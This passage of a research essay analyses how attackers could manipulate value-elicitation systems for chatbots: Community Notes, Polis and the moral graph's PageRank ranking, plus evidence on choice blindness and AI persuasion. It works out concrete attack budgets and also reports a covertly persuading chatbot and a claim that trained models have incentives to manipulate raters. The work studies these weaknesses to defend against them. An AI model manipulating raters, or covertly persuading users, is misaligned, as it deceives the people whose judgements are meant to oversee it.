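Coordinated raters attacked only the helpful notes that leaned one way. On average over 100 simulations, they had to make up about 20 percent of raters to suppress all their targets. The algorithm then published about 1 percent of the notes on the targeted side, down from about 20 percent, while notes on the other side were almost unaffected. The coordinated group probably had to be larger because each member attacked only about half of the helpful notes.

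These thresholds assume that honest raters are not polarised and don't favour notes from their own side. When Truong and colleagues varied these assumptions, the share of coordinated raters needed to suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes ranged from 5 to 19 percent. With no attack, the algorithm still left about 30 to 40 percent of the helpful notes unpublished, even under fairly favourable assumptions.

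The system broke down suddenly because of how it filters out unreliable raters. It ignores anyone whose ratings match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. This removes most bad raters while they are few, but once there are enough of them to change the decisions, their ratings match and the filter keeps them. When attackers coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

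The two attack studies imply similar numbers of ratings per note, although they measured different attacks. Selvam and colleagues found that promoting one chosen note took fewer than ten ratings. Truong and colleagues found that suppressing all helpful notes, or all those on one side, took a tenth or more of all raters. The simulated notes had 92 ratings on average, so 12 percent of raters means about 11 hostile ratings per note, and 20 percent means about 18. On a platform with more than a million raters, 12 percent would be well over 100,000 accounts, but an attacker interested in one note would not need most of them. In an appendix, Selvam and colleagues also found that a handful of ratings could push many displayed notes back below the threshold.

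The two studies also use different data. Real ratings include habits that a simulation may miss, but they don't show which notes were truly helpful. With simulated ratings, researchers know which notes are helpful, but the error rates depend on their assumptions. Neither study tested the full system that X runs. The attack that promoted notes ignored the additional checks, and Truong and colleagues discuss only one safeguard, the filter for unreliable raters. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many accounts would defeat Community Notes today.

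### From factual notes to values

The Community Notes equation also works with opinions. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes the same mathematics with "agree" votes on statements in place of helpfulness ratings. A developer could therefore use it to choose principles for a chatbot, and accounts with invented histories could attack it in the same way. Polis has the same basic weakness because it also infers people's viewpoints from their votes.

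In both systems, the number of fake accounts an attacker needs depends on how many honest votes the other side has cast on the item. Faking secular support in the pastor example took nearly 600 accounts, because each new vote moves the secular group's average only slightly. The Community Notes example took ten because only ten liberals had rated the note. A large consultation can collect hundreds of votes on each statement, but half of Gelauff's conversations had fewer than about 80. If the smaller group had cast 20 of those, an attacker might need only a dozen or so accounts.

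Organisers are less likely to notice an attack on value statements than one on factual notes. A journalist can check whether a note about abortion statistics is accurate, and a run of inaccurate displayed notes would be a warning sign, but there is no such check for whether a chatbot ought to mention a pastor. The bridging score for that statement measures how widely people accept it, and faked acceptance looks the same as real acceptance.

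The safeguards also become harder to justify. Filtering out people who rarely match the outcome would exclude unusual values, as the leaderboard defences would. Giving more weight to users who agree with the consensus after adjusting for their viewpoint has a similar problem. A single left-right scale may describe opinions about political posts fairly well, but two people at the same point on it can still disagree about euthanasia, animal welfare or how blunt a chatbot should be.

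The power to block statements is more attractive to attackers when the subject is values. A campaign that wants a chatbot to stay silent about religion only has to make each rival principle look divisive, without winning support for a principle of its own. Sincere minorities can use the same power, and protecting them is one reason to choose a bridging rule, so organisers would lose much of the rule's benefit if they removed that power.

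Better formulas for measuring disagreement may not solve the problem of fake accounts. One alternative that Blair and colleagues propose takes every pair of people who approve a statement and adds up how often the two differ on other statements. It handled missing votes much better than Polis did. But two fake accounts that both approve the attacker's statement and vote in opposite ways on everything else would add as much to its score as any pair can. The method also gives every statement equal weight when measuring disagreement, so someone who submits many versions of one statement can make the division over it count for more. Organisers would have to remove near-copies, as they would in a pairwise survey.

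An attacker could also write a statement that each side interprets differently. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that people may post content just to score well with a bridging algorithm, and that such algorithms may favour bland, generic statements, a complaint Klingefjord and colleagues also make. However, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that ambiguous statements on Polis did not win more support across groups, and suggests that people on both sides may respond better to concrete solutions. But these were ordinary statements, and a campaign that tested its wording on both sides beforehand might do better.

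Developers can avoid inferring viewpoints from votes by fixing the groups in advance. Remesh, another consultation platform, usually does this, for example with Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a statement by its approval in the least supportive group. Inventing a voting history then does not help an attacker, who has to pass as a member of the other group. How hard that is depends on how the organisers check identities. In the abortion consultation, recruiting a panel and asking its members their religion before voting began would make such an attack considerably harder, but the organisers would have to decide which divisions matter. If they grouped people only by religion, a statement could score well while dividing men from women or young people from old.

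## The moral graph and its claim to be harder to manipulate

Fixing the groups in advance makes it harder to fake support from the other side, but people still vote on short statements that anyone can copy. Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), the process that produces the moral graph, collects values cards instead. Klingefjord and colleagues say that an alignment target needs six properties, including robustness, and that robustness is one of those on which MGE most improves on earlier methods.

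### From an interview to a ranking

For their case study, they recruited 500 people through the survey platform Prolific, matched to the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One was the girl's question about abortion, another came from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the rioters of January 6 had used. The median participant needed 15 minutes for the whole process, which works as follows:

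1. **Interview.** OpenAI's model GPT-4 asks what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, the interviewer asks what good thing the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or what somebody they admire would pay attention to.
2. **Values card.** The model turns the answers into a short list of things to pay attention to, leaving out those that are only a means to an end. The participant can ask for changes. In the study, 97 percent of participants arrived at a card.
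3. **Merging.** A program looks for earlier cards that would direct a person's attention to the same things. If it finds one, the participant sees the earlier card and says how well it fits.
4. **Story.** GPT-4 looks for pairs of cards that might be weaker and wiser versions of the same concern. It then writes a story about somebody who moves from one to the other.
5. **Judgement.** Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. The possible answers are yes, no and not sure.
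6. **Link.** If a majority agrees, the graph gains a link from the less wise card to the wiser one. The link applies in a particular context, such as "When advising someone in distress".
7. **Ranking.** PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, scores the cards in each context. A card scores highly if many links point to it, or if the links come from high-scoring cards.

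In the moral graph, one value is "wiser" than another if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies what mattered in the second or balances it with other concerns. In one story, a parent who used to focus on discipline realises that the real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity leads to it more reliably. Participants agreed that this parent had become wiser. They saw no such relation between curiosity and a healthy family environment, so the graph has no link between the two.

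The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. A developer could use it to train a model by finding the context of each conversation, looking up the winning card and rewarding replies that follow it. Klingefjord and colleagues left that training to later work.

### The argument for robustness

They define a target as robust if a resourceful third party can't easily push it towards values of its own choosing. They argue that MGE achieves this, starting from the claim that a slogan such as "Abortion is murder" is not a value, although a value may lie behind it. The interviewer tries to record that value without the slogan by asking about the participant's own choices.

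The argument then relies on what people know from experience. Someone who regularly acts on a value learns what to look for. A person who values intimacy with friends, for instance, notices whether a restaurant allows for it. Someone who has only heard a rousing speech about the value lacks this knowledge. A campaign can spread a slogan quickly, but it can't supply the experience the interviewer asks about. Klingefjord and colleagues claim only that their values are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate".

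*OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the study (October 2023), concludes that a marketing slogan or new social norm is unlikely to enter the graph, because the interviewer keeps asking what people care about underneath. The report adds that outsiders can inspect the graph, so they could catch an AI company that tampered with it to favour its own business.

The judgements about wisdom should provide another filter, because a group that gets a doctrinaire card through the interview would still have to convince others that the card is wise. In the abortion conversation that a language model rated as the most ideological, the participant began by writing that abortion would be murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The interview led to a card called "Religious Adherence". Other participants judged it less wise than "Faith-anchored personal growth",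 a card that asks the chatbot to consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and her conscience.

In two footnotes, Klingefjord and colleagues limit the claim to well-meaning participants, such as people who repeat a slogan about an issue they haven't thought much about. They leave hacking and sophisticated bad actors to later work. Their post on the forum LessWrong, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, repeats the paper's broader statement that a robust target and process would shut down manipulation by money, rhetoric or hacking, but this statement describes the goal rather than a finding about MGE.

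### What the case study measured

To test robustness, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model rate each participant's first message from 1 to 5 for ideology, based on slogans, strong judgements about other people's lives and attempts to persuade the reader. They then compared these ratings with participants' survey answers about whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Participants overwhelmingly said yes, and their answers did not correlate with how ideological their first message had been. A correlation might have meant that strongly ideological people felt the process was trying to convert them.

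This is a useful finding about acceptance, but satisfaction scores don't measure resistance to manipulation, and nobody in the study tried to manipulate the process. Participants might have been just as satisfied if the interviewer had only restated their slogan in softer words. Since 89 percent of participants felt well represented, there was also little variation in satisfaction that could be linked to ideology.

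The "Religious Adherence" conversation shows how hard it is to tell a deeper concern from a softened slogan. When the interviewer asked for a personal experience, the participant described a pregnancy scare at college, how frightened she had been, and how little she had thought about others. Her card includes almost none of this. It lists situations where religious beliefs guide the user's decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit those beliefs, and the consequences of not following them, a list anyone could have written from the slogan alone.

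She also said the card should apply only to Christians, because encouraging people in other faiths would violate her own. The interviewer told her that the card would not guide the chatbot's conversations with all users, and accepted it without the restriction. But the project's stated aim was a single model for everyone, so on this point the process recorded something she had explicitly rejected.

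The evidence for the second filter has a similar problem. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues say that 89 percent of participants whose card lost endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. The main text describes a different question. Participants saw their own card, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether their card had ended up in a fair position. People can accept a result as fair and still prefer their own value.

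The team also ran two consultations on Polis with 300 people each, one of them about the abortion question. MGE scored higher than Polis on every survey question about legitimacy. Neither platform faced an attack, so the comparison doesn't show which of them is harder to manipulate.

### Whether people can fake a value they don't live by

Another result from the case study bears on the claim about experience. Participants saw six cards, some of them from interviews about the other two questions, and chose those that would be wise for their own question. They chose cards from other questions about as often (38.3 percent of the time) as cards from their own (38.2 percent). Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. But if a card from an interview about homework suits the abortion question equally well, it probably contains little that only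 experience of abortion decisions could teach. The program picked the six cards for their similarity to the participant's own card, which may explain part of the result.

More recent evidence casts doubt on how much an interview reveals about people's choices. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten open questions about different areas of life, then three to five follow-up questions based on the answers. Participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas in which values conflict, and another model, GPT-5, tried to predict those answers from the interviews.

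| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete interview | 40.0% |
| Ten main questions only | 39.5% |
| Interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The interviews did not measurably improve the predictions, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than four fixed ones. To find out why, Su and colleagues had a third model review the wrong predictions on single-choice questions. In 85 percent of these cases, the model found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. The interviews did help identify people's personality types, so they contained information, but not the kind that determines a decision.

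The argument for MGE depends on the assumption that an interview reveals how a person chooses. If an hour of conversation reveals so little about how honest people decide, an interviewer will struggle to tell within 15 minutes whether somebody lives by the value they describe. However, this evidence is indirect, because Su and colleagues asked about life in general, whereas MGE interviews are about the specific question the chatbot has to answer. A values card also records what a person thinks the chatbot should attend to, which may be worth knowing even if it doesn't predict their behaviour.

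In MGE, GPT-4 also drafts the card, so an attacker only has to give plausible answers. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small chatbot from 2024, shows that a model can produce the contents of a card with no participant at all. Its training data came from a series of prompts that made a language model list what deserves attention in each situation, such as the feeling "of being fully alive and present in the moment" for questions about risky thrills. An attacker could use the same method to prepare a list and a life story to go with it. Westwood's survey agent has already kept up a consistent persona through a whole questionnaire.

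The premise is therefore most plausible for people who repeat a slogan and improvise when the interviewer asks about it, and much less plausible for people who prepare. Researchers could test it by interviewing people who hold a value and people paid to pretend they hold it, then checking whether judges can tell the two groups' values cards apart. No such test seems to have been published.

### How few judgements decide a link

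An attacker who gets through the interview can also vote on the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report how many people judged each link, in the main text or the appendices, but their other figures set an upper limit on the average. Five hundred people reading three stories each make 1,500 judgements, an average of 15 for each of 100 links. The true average must be lower because some judgements went to pairs that never became links.

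With so few judgements, a handful of attackers can change the result. Suppose 15 honest participants read about somebody who used to help people think a decision through and now urges them to see a pastor. Five say the person became wiser, which is too few to create a link. If six attackers say the same, the vote is 11 out of 21 and the link enters the graph. GPT-4 writes each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so the story may persuade some honest participants, and the attackers would then need fewer votes.

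MGE selects the stories closest to each participant's own card. Someone whose card is about pastoral guidance will probably get the stories about pastoral guidance, so six accounts might be enough to get those six votes. Merging makes this easier still, because attackers who describe the same value receive the same card and probably the same stories. If the program instead assigned stories at random from a pool of 100, each story would reach 3 percent of participants, and the attackers would need about 200 accounts. Random pairing in a wiki survey also makes it harder for attackers to reach the item they want to vote on.

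Choosing similar stories makes sense because people judge best what they have thought about. As a compromise, organisers could choose at random among the stories about the same question. If the 100 links were spread evenly over the three questions, getting six votes on one story would then take about 66 accounts.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report describes a stricter rule than a simple majority. The team dropped a link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were widely scattered. Only 71 possible links had enough votes to be considered, and the team dropped two of them. These figures don't match the 100 links in the later paper. Even if all 1,500 judgements had gone to those 71 pairs, each pair would have received only about 21.

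Stricter rules for accepting links make bad links harder to create but good ones easier to block. Suppose 13 of 15 honest participants support a link and the other two would reverse it. Under a simple majority, attackers need 11 hostile votes to remove the link. If the organisers drop any link that more than a quarter of voters would reverse, attackers need only three. Polis gives small groups a similar power to block statements.

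### Planting values in the ranking

The last step, PageRank, offers another way to attack. The method imagines somebody wandering through the graph. At each step, the wanderer usually follows a link to a wiser card and sometimes jumps to a card at random. A card's score is the share of time the wanderer spends there. With the usual setting of 0.85 for the chance of following a link, the score of card *v* is

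$$s(v) = b + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{s(u)}{\ell(u)}$$

*b* is the small score that every card gets from random jumps. The sum covers each card *u* that links to *v*, and *ℓ(u)* is the number of links that leave *u*. Klingefjord and colleagues don't state which setting they used, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

If *b* is 1, a card with no incoming links scores 1. Suppose an attacker plants ten such cards, each with a single link to the card the attacker wants to promote. Together they add 10 × 0.85 × 1, or 8.5, which raises the promoted card's score from 1 to 9.5. The cards in the case study averaged little more than one incoming link each, and the ranking covers one context at a time, so a card with ten incoming links would probably finish at or near the top.

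Computer scientists have long known about this weakness. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) measures how much a spammer has to spend to gain a given share of the total score. Under PageRank with uniform random jumps, the spammer doesn't have to spend anything. The paper proves that the same is true of any ranking that doesn't rely on a set of trusted pages. If a spammer copies the entire graph, one of the two copies must receive at least half of the total score, and the ranking method can't distinguish the original from the copy. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) likewise concludes that PageRank can't limit what an attacker gains from false identities.

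These results assume that new pages or identities take no effort to create, but each planted values card requires an interview, and merging may then cancel its effect. In the case study, nearly 500 interviews produced only 85 values after merging, or about six people per value. If the program merges the ten planted cards into one, they add 0.85 to the promoted card's score instead of 8.5. The attacker therefore has to write cards that differ enough to stay separate but are close enough to the promoted card for GPT-4 to write stories connecting them. Someone with access to a similar model could practise this in advance.

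The majority rule makes the attack even harder. Ten accounts provide only 30 judgements, or three for each of the ten planted links. If organisers required at least ten judgements per link, and no honest participants happened to see these stories, the attacker would need 100 judgements, which would take 34 accounts, or about 6 percent of all participants. At 15 minutes each, one person could complete the interviews and votes in eight and a half hours. Getting 34 accounts into a recruited panel might be harder.

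Merging can also help an attacker who arrives early. The collection of cards starts empty, so the first person to describe a value determines the wording that later participants with the same value receive. For example, an early card about finding a wise mentor might mention religious leaders first. Participants can object to a poor match, but 95 percent felt their merged card represented them well, and many might overlook a slight slant.

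An easier attack uses the current winner's score. Suppose the winning card scores 6 and has no outgoing links. If participants accept one link from it to the attacker's card, the attacker's card scores 1 + 0.85 × 6 = 6.1 and takes first place. Many honest participants will probably judge the story for this link, because their own cards resemble the winner. If 20 of 60 honest judges accepted it, the attacker would need 21 more votes.

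The process should work this way when the new card really is wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of "Informed Autonomy", the most common card among women who had considered an abortion. As more judgements came in, it rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. They treat this as evidence that the graph can be used to find expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. But a method that can rank a card above its direct support will do the same for a planted card that has the necessary links.

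Organisers could reduce the advantage of planted cards with a small change, making the chance of a random jump to a card depend on how many people submitted it. Ten planted cards, each submitted by one person, would then start with the weight of ten people. They would add about 1.4 times the starting score of an average card, compared with 8.5 times under uniform jumps. Farach-Colton and colleagues suggest a stronger remedy, in which every jump leads to a trusted page. For a moral graph, the trusted pages could be cards from participants whose identity the organisers have checked in person. An attacker would then need links from cards that already rank well, but the organisers would gain more influence over the result by choosing whom to trust.

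### Cycles as a warning sign

Klingefjord and Edelman considered hostile groups when they designed the process. In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an August 2023 post from the Meaning Alignment Institute, they hope manipulation will show up as cycles, in which one value appears wiser than a second, the second wiser than a third, and the third wiser than the first. They expect rival groups to create cycles because each will call its own value wiser. They propose removing the links involved and settling the dispute another way. The case study produced one small cycle, and the team ignored its links when computing the ranking.

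The rule of ignoring cycles does prevent one efficient attack, in which two cards link to each other. The wanderer keeps moving back and forth between them, which raises each card's score from 1 to about 6.7. A one-way link from one card would raise the other's score only to 1.85. Nasrulin and colleagues describe loops as the most effective way to attack PageRank, even in versions that start from a trusted point.

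However, the rule would not detect the attacks described above. Ten planted cards that all point at one target form no cycle. A single organised group doesn't create one either if nobody organises against it. If two groups of equal size fight over the same pair of cards, neither gets a majority, so the graph has no link between those cards. A lack of cycles is therefore weak evidence that nobody interfered.

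Attackers could even exploit the rule to remove an honest link. Suppose honest participants have agreed that card B is wiser than card A, creating a link from A to B. An attacker could add a link from B to a third card, and another from the third card back to A. The three links would then form a cycle, and the organisers would ignore all of them.

### Later work and the missing trial

The team's later projects apply or extend the idea. The Meaning Alignment Institute's undated project list, *Research Applications*, includes a large synthetic moral graph, tests of whether AI models can solve coordination problems, and a plan to use moral graphs in debates over housing policy in San Francisco, but no attack on the elicitation process. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord wrote with more than two dozen others, extends their approach from AI systems to institutions. None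 of the posts the Institute had listed by February 2026 announces an adversarial trial, and nobody else appears to have published one.

Even if a graph withstood such a trial, problems could still arise in training. A commenter on the LessWrong post praised the paper but objected to its suggestion that values cards make a model less likely to exploit flaws in its target. The commenter argued that a model trained hard to produce text that people rate highly on particular values still has an incentive to manipulate the raters.

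A trial of the elicitation process would be fairly easy to design. Organisers could show half of the participants a slogan campaign before their interviews and build a separate graph from each half, which would test the claim about well-meaning people. To test the claim against hostile people, they could pay a known number of participants to get a chosen card to the top, then repeat the attack with the same budget on Polis and on a pairwise survey. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the institute estimated in 2023 that a worldwide study with 100 questions would cost $50,000 for participants and computing, and a trial with three questions could be much smaller.

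## Experiments on how easily stated values are moved

A trial that showed some participants a slogan campaign would have to separate the campaign's effect from ordinary inconsistency, because people often answer the same moral question differently on different days.

### How much answers change without an attacker

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people on Prolific which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The larger of the paper's two studies analysed responses from 52 people.

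On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. On the three pairs that divided people, they gave the other answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. Someone who does so 14 percent of the time will give different answers in two sessions about a quarter of the time. Only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six pairs. The unusual answers took longer than the usual ones, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause. People wavered most when they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

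A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. The 404 people analysed completed three to five sessions each and departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

Even random inconsistency in people's answers makes a vote easier to manipulate. Suppose 550 of 1,000 people usually prefer reply A to the girl's question about abortion and 450 usually prefer reply B, but each person votes against their usual preference 14 percent of the time. A then wins by about 536 to 464. An attacker needs 73 extra votes to put B ahead, compared with 101 if everyone were consistent.

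Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two collections of human ratings used in research on RLHF. In one, the same person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 29 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17 percent by more than 30.

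The less consistent half of these raters also judged prompts less harmful, by 13.2 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing people at random would also flip some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain the whole figure. But a developer could make a chatbot stricter or more permissive partly by choosing which raters to filter out, and could defend that choice as quality control. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering makes the trained model better.

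### Secretly reversing people's answers

Psychologists have also tested whether people notice when somebody changes their answers, and they call the failure to notice "choice blindness". In the original experiment, Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen picture and asked for reasons. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenters used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants missed 87 percent of these swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

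People can also fail to notice changes to their answers on moral questions. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a paper survey that secretly reversed two of each participant's answers about moral principles and current controversies. At least one reversal went unnoticed by 69 percent of participants, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) altered people's answers on political issues during a close Swedish election so that the answers appeared to belong to the opposing camp. Participants noticed at most 22 percent of the changes.

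The evidence is less clear on whether such a trick changes what people want afterwards. The Swedish experiment shifted voting intentions, but an Argentine version, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift. Its participants were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. In the US, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people like the swapped-in option more within seconds of the swap. None of these results shows that the change lasts.

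*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to RLHF. Fifty people on Prolific compared pairs of chatbot replies. Four times each, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They detected 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. The swaps were easy to miss because the page showed only one reply and participants had no strong prior views about the texts. People would probably notice more swaps about abortion, since detection rates are higher for moral and political answers.

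Wu also tested 15 language models as judges by calmly and falsely telling each that it had preferred the other reply. Nine models corrected the error at least 98.5 percent of the time, and the other six 67 to 96 percent of the time. The comparison with people is uneven because the models could still see the earlier conversation. When Wu kept only the model's choice and removed its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52 percent of the false statements, up from 1.5 percent. In another test, Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to reconsider. The median model gave in 91 percent of the time, so replacing human labellers with AI judges would introduce a different weakness.

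An outside campaigner can't use choice blindness, because it requires control over what participants see, so it matters more for tampering by an insider or a hacker. If somebody altered 100 stored answers and the organisers asked the participants to confirm them, only about nine would object at the rate Wu found. Organisers could ask people to choose again between both replies, but people's ordinary inconsistency would hide small-scale tampering. Choice blindness also weakens the moral graph study's finding that 95 percent of participants said their merged values card represented them well, because people often accept answers they never gave.

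Tampering can also be hard to see in a trained reward model. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels used to train two such models. Reversing 10 percent lowered the smaller model's score on the standard accuracy test by less than one percentage point. The smaller model's average scoring gap between better and worse replies halved when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's gap halved at about 33 percent. The gap nearly disappeared when Wu reversed the 30 percent of labels where the two replies were closest, but stayed mostly intact when Wu reversed the clearest 30 percent. People also waver most on close calls, so the labels that matter most to the model may be the easiest to change.

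### Changing people's minds by argument

Campaigners who can't alter people's answers can still try to persuade the people giving them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The table compares the resulting shifts with those of people who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

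| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who were opposed at first, 48 percent ended up in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

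The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. A campaign therefore gains less from AI when everyone's messages have to be short.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, typically ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In earlier experiments, about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the US, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

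People may resist persuasion more when their own money is at stake, so the fourth experiment asked participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

In all these experiments, participants had agreed to talk with someone about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more everyday situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive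 conversation.

| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, so its effect may have been small partly because people seldom discuss economic policy. Participants in a consultation on abortion, by contrast, have already agreed to spend time on the subject.

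These trials mostly concern policies, and moral judgements might behave differently. Intelligibberish's *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a persuasive chatbot and others with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot had large effects, which grew over the next two weeks. That would be the opposite of the pattern in Hackenburg and colleagues' data, but the sample is very small and the account is second-hand.

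### What a campaign could achieve

A campaign has to reach people as well as convince them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes both steps when comparing the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning. When the organisers recruit a random panel, reaching people is the harder step. Suppose a panel of 1,000 would favour reply A by 550 to 450. To win, B's supporters have to change 51 minds, which means talking to about 243 panellists if each conversation has the effect that Velez and colleagues measured for open persuasion. A campaign that doesn't know who will be on the panel would have to reach the same share of the whole population, about a quarter of all adults.

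Cheaper methods reach more people but move them less. Political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research. Eight weeks of covert argument with every member of the panel would change about ten votes. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). But the AI need not chat with each person, since Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found little evidence that tailored messages or conversations persuade much better than one generic message. This finding is hard to reconcile with the very large effects of conversation in newer trials, though improvements in the models may explain the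 difference.

Once the panel has been chosen, the campaign's task is much easier if the names leak or panellists can talk to outsiders. At 14 minutes each, 243 conversations would take one person about 57 hours, but an AI system could hold them all at once. Organisers can reduce the risk by keeping the members' names secret and the voting period short. Neither step helps much with an open website, where a campaign can persuade people anywhere and then send them the link.

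Because the effects fade, a campaign would do best to argue just before people answer. A chatbot trained on those answers could continue to reflect them after the participants had gone back to their old views, until the developer asked again. Organisers could check for this by asking part of the panel the same questions a few months later. A large swing back towards earlier opinion would suggest that something temporary had influenced the original answers.

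A campaign may also find it easier to make opponents doubt their views than to make supporters more confident. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days but did not increase it, even when the AI tried to. Doubt could affect the result even of a vote that ignores confidence, if less certain people waver more between the options.

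Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence so far that anyone has used AI persuasion this effectively outside experiments, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. That is reassuring about national elections, which many researchers watch. A consultation with 1,000 participants gets far less attention, and the effect of a successful persuasion campaign there might look like an ordinary result.

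### Whether the format of the answer matters

These experiments do not directly support the idea that pairwise choices resist persuasion better than ratings or reasoned statements. Testing that would require showing the same argument to several groups and having each group answer in a different format, which none of the experiments did. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions with ratings, while Wu and Boerstler and colleagues used pairwise choices but did not try to persuade anyone.

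The closest comparison is between opinions and actions, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured the effects of AI conversations on both. Citing this work, Hackenburg and colleagues say that effects on opinions and effects on actions can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at producing political action. An argument's effect on ratings may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on other kinds of response.

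Pairwise choices could be harder or easier to move than ratings, depending on where people start. Suppose 100 people each have a position from 0 to 100, where anyone below 50 chooses reply A and anyone above 50 chooses B. A campaign moves everybody ten points towards B, so the average rating rises by ten. If 30 people started between 40 and 50, B gains 30 votes. If half started at 20 and half at 80, B gains none. The campaign would therefore change few pairwise choices on a polarised question, but many on a question where a lot of people are undecided.

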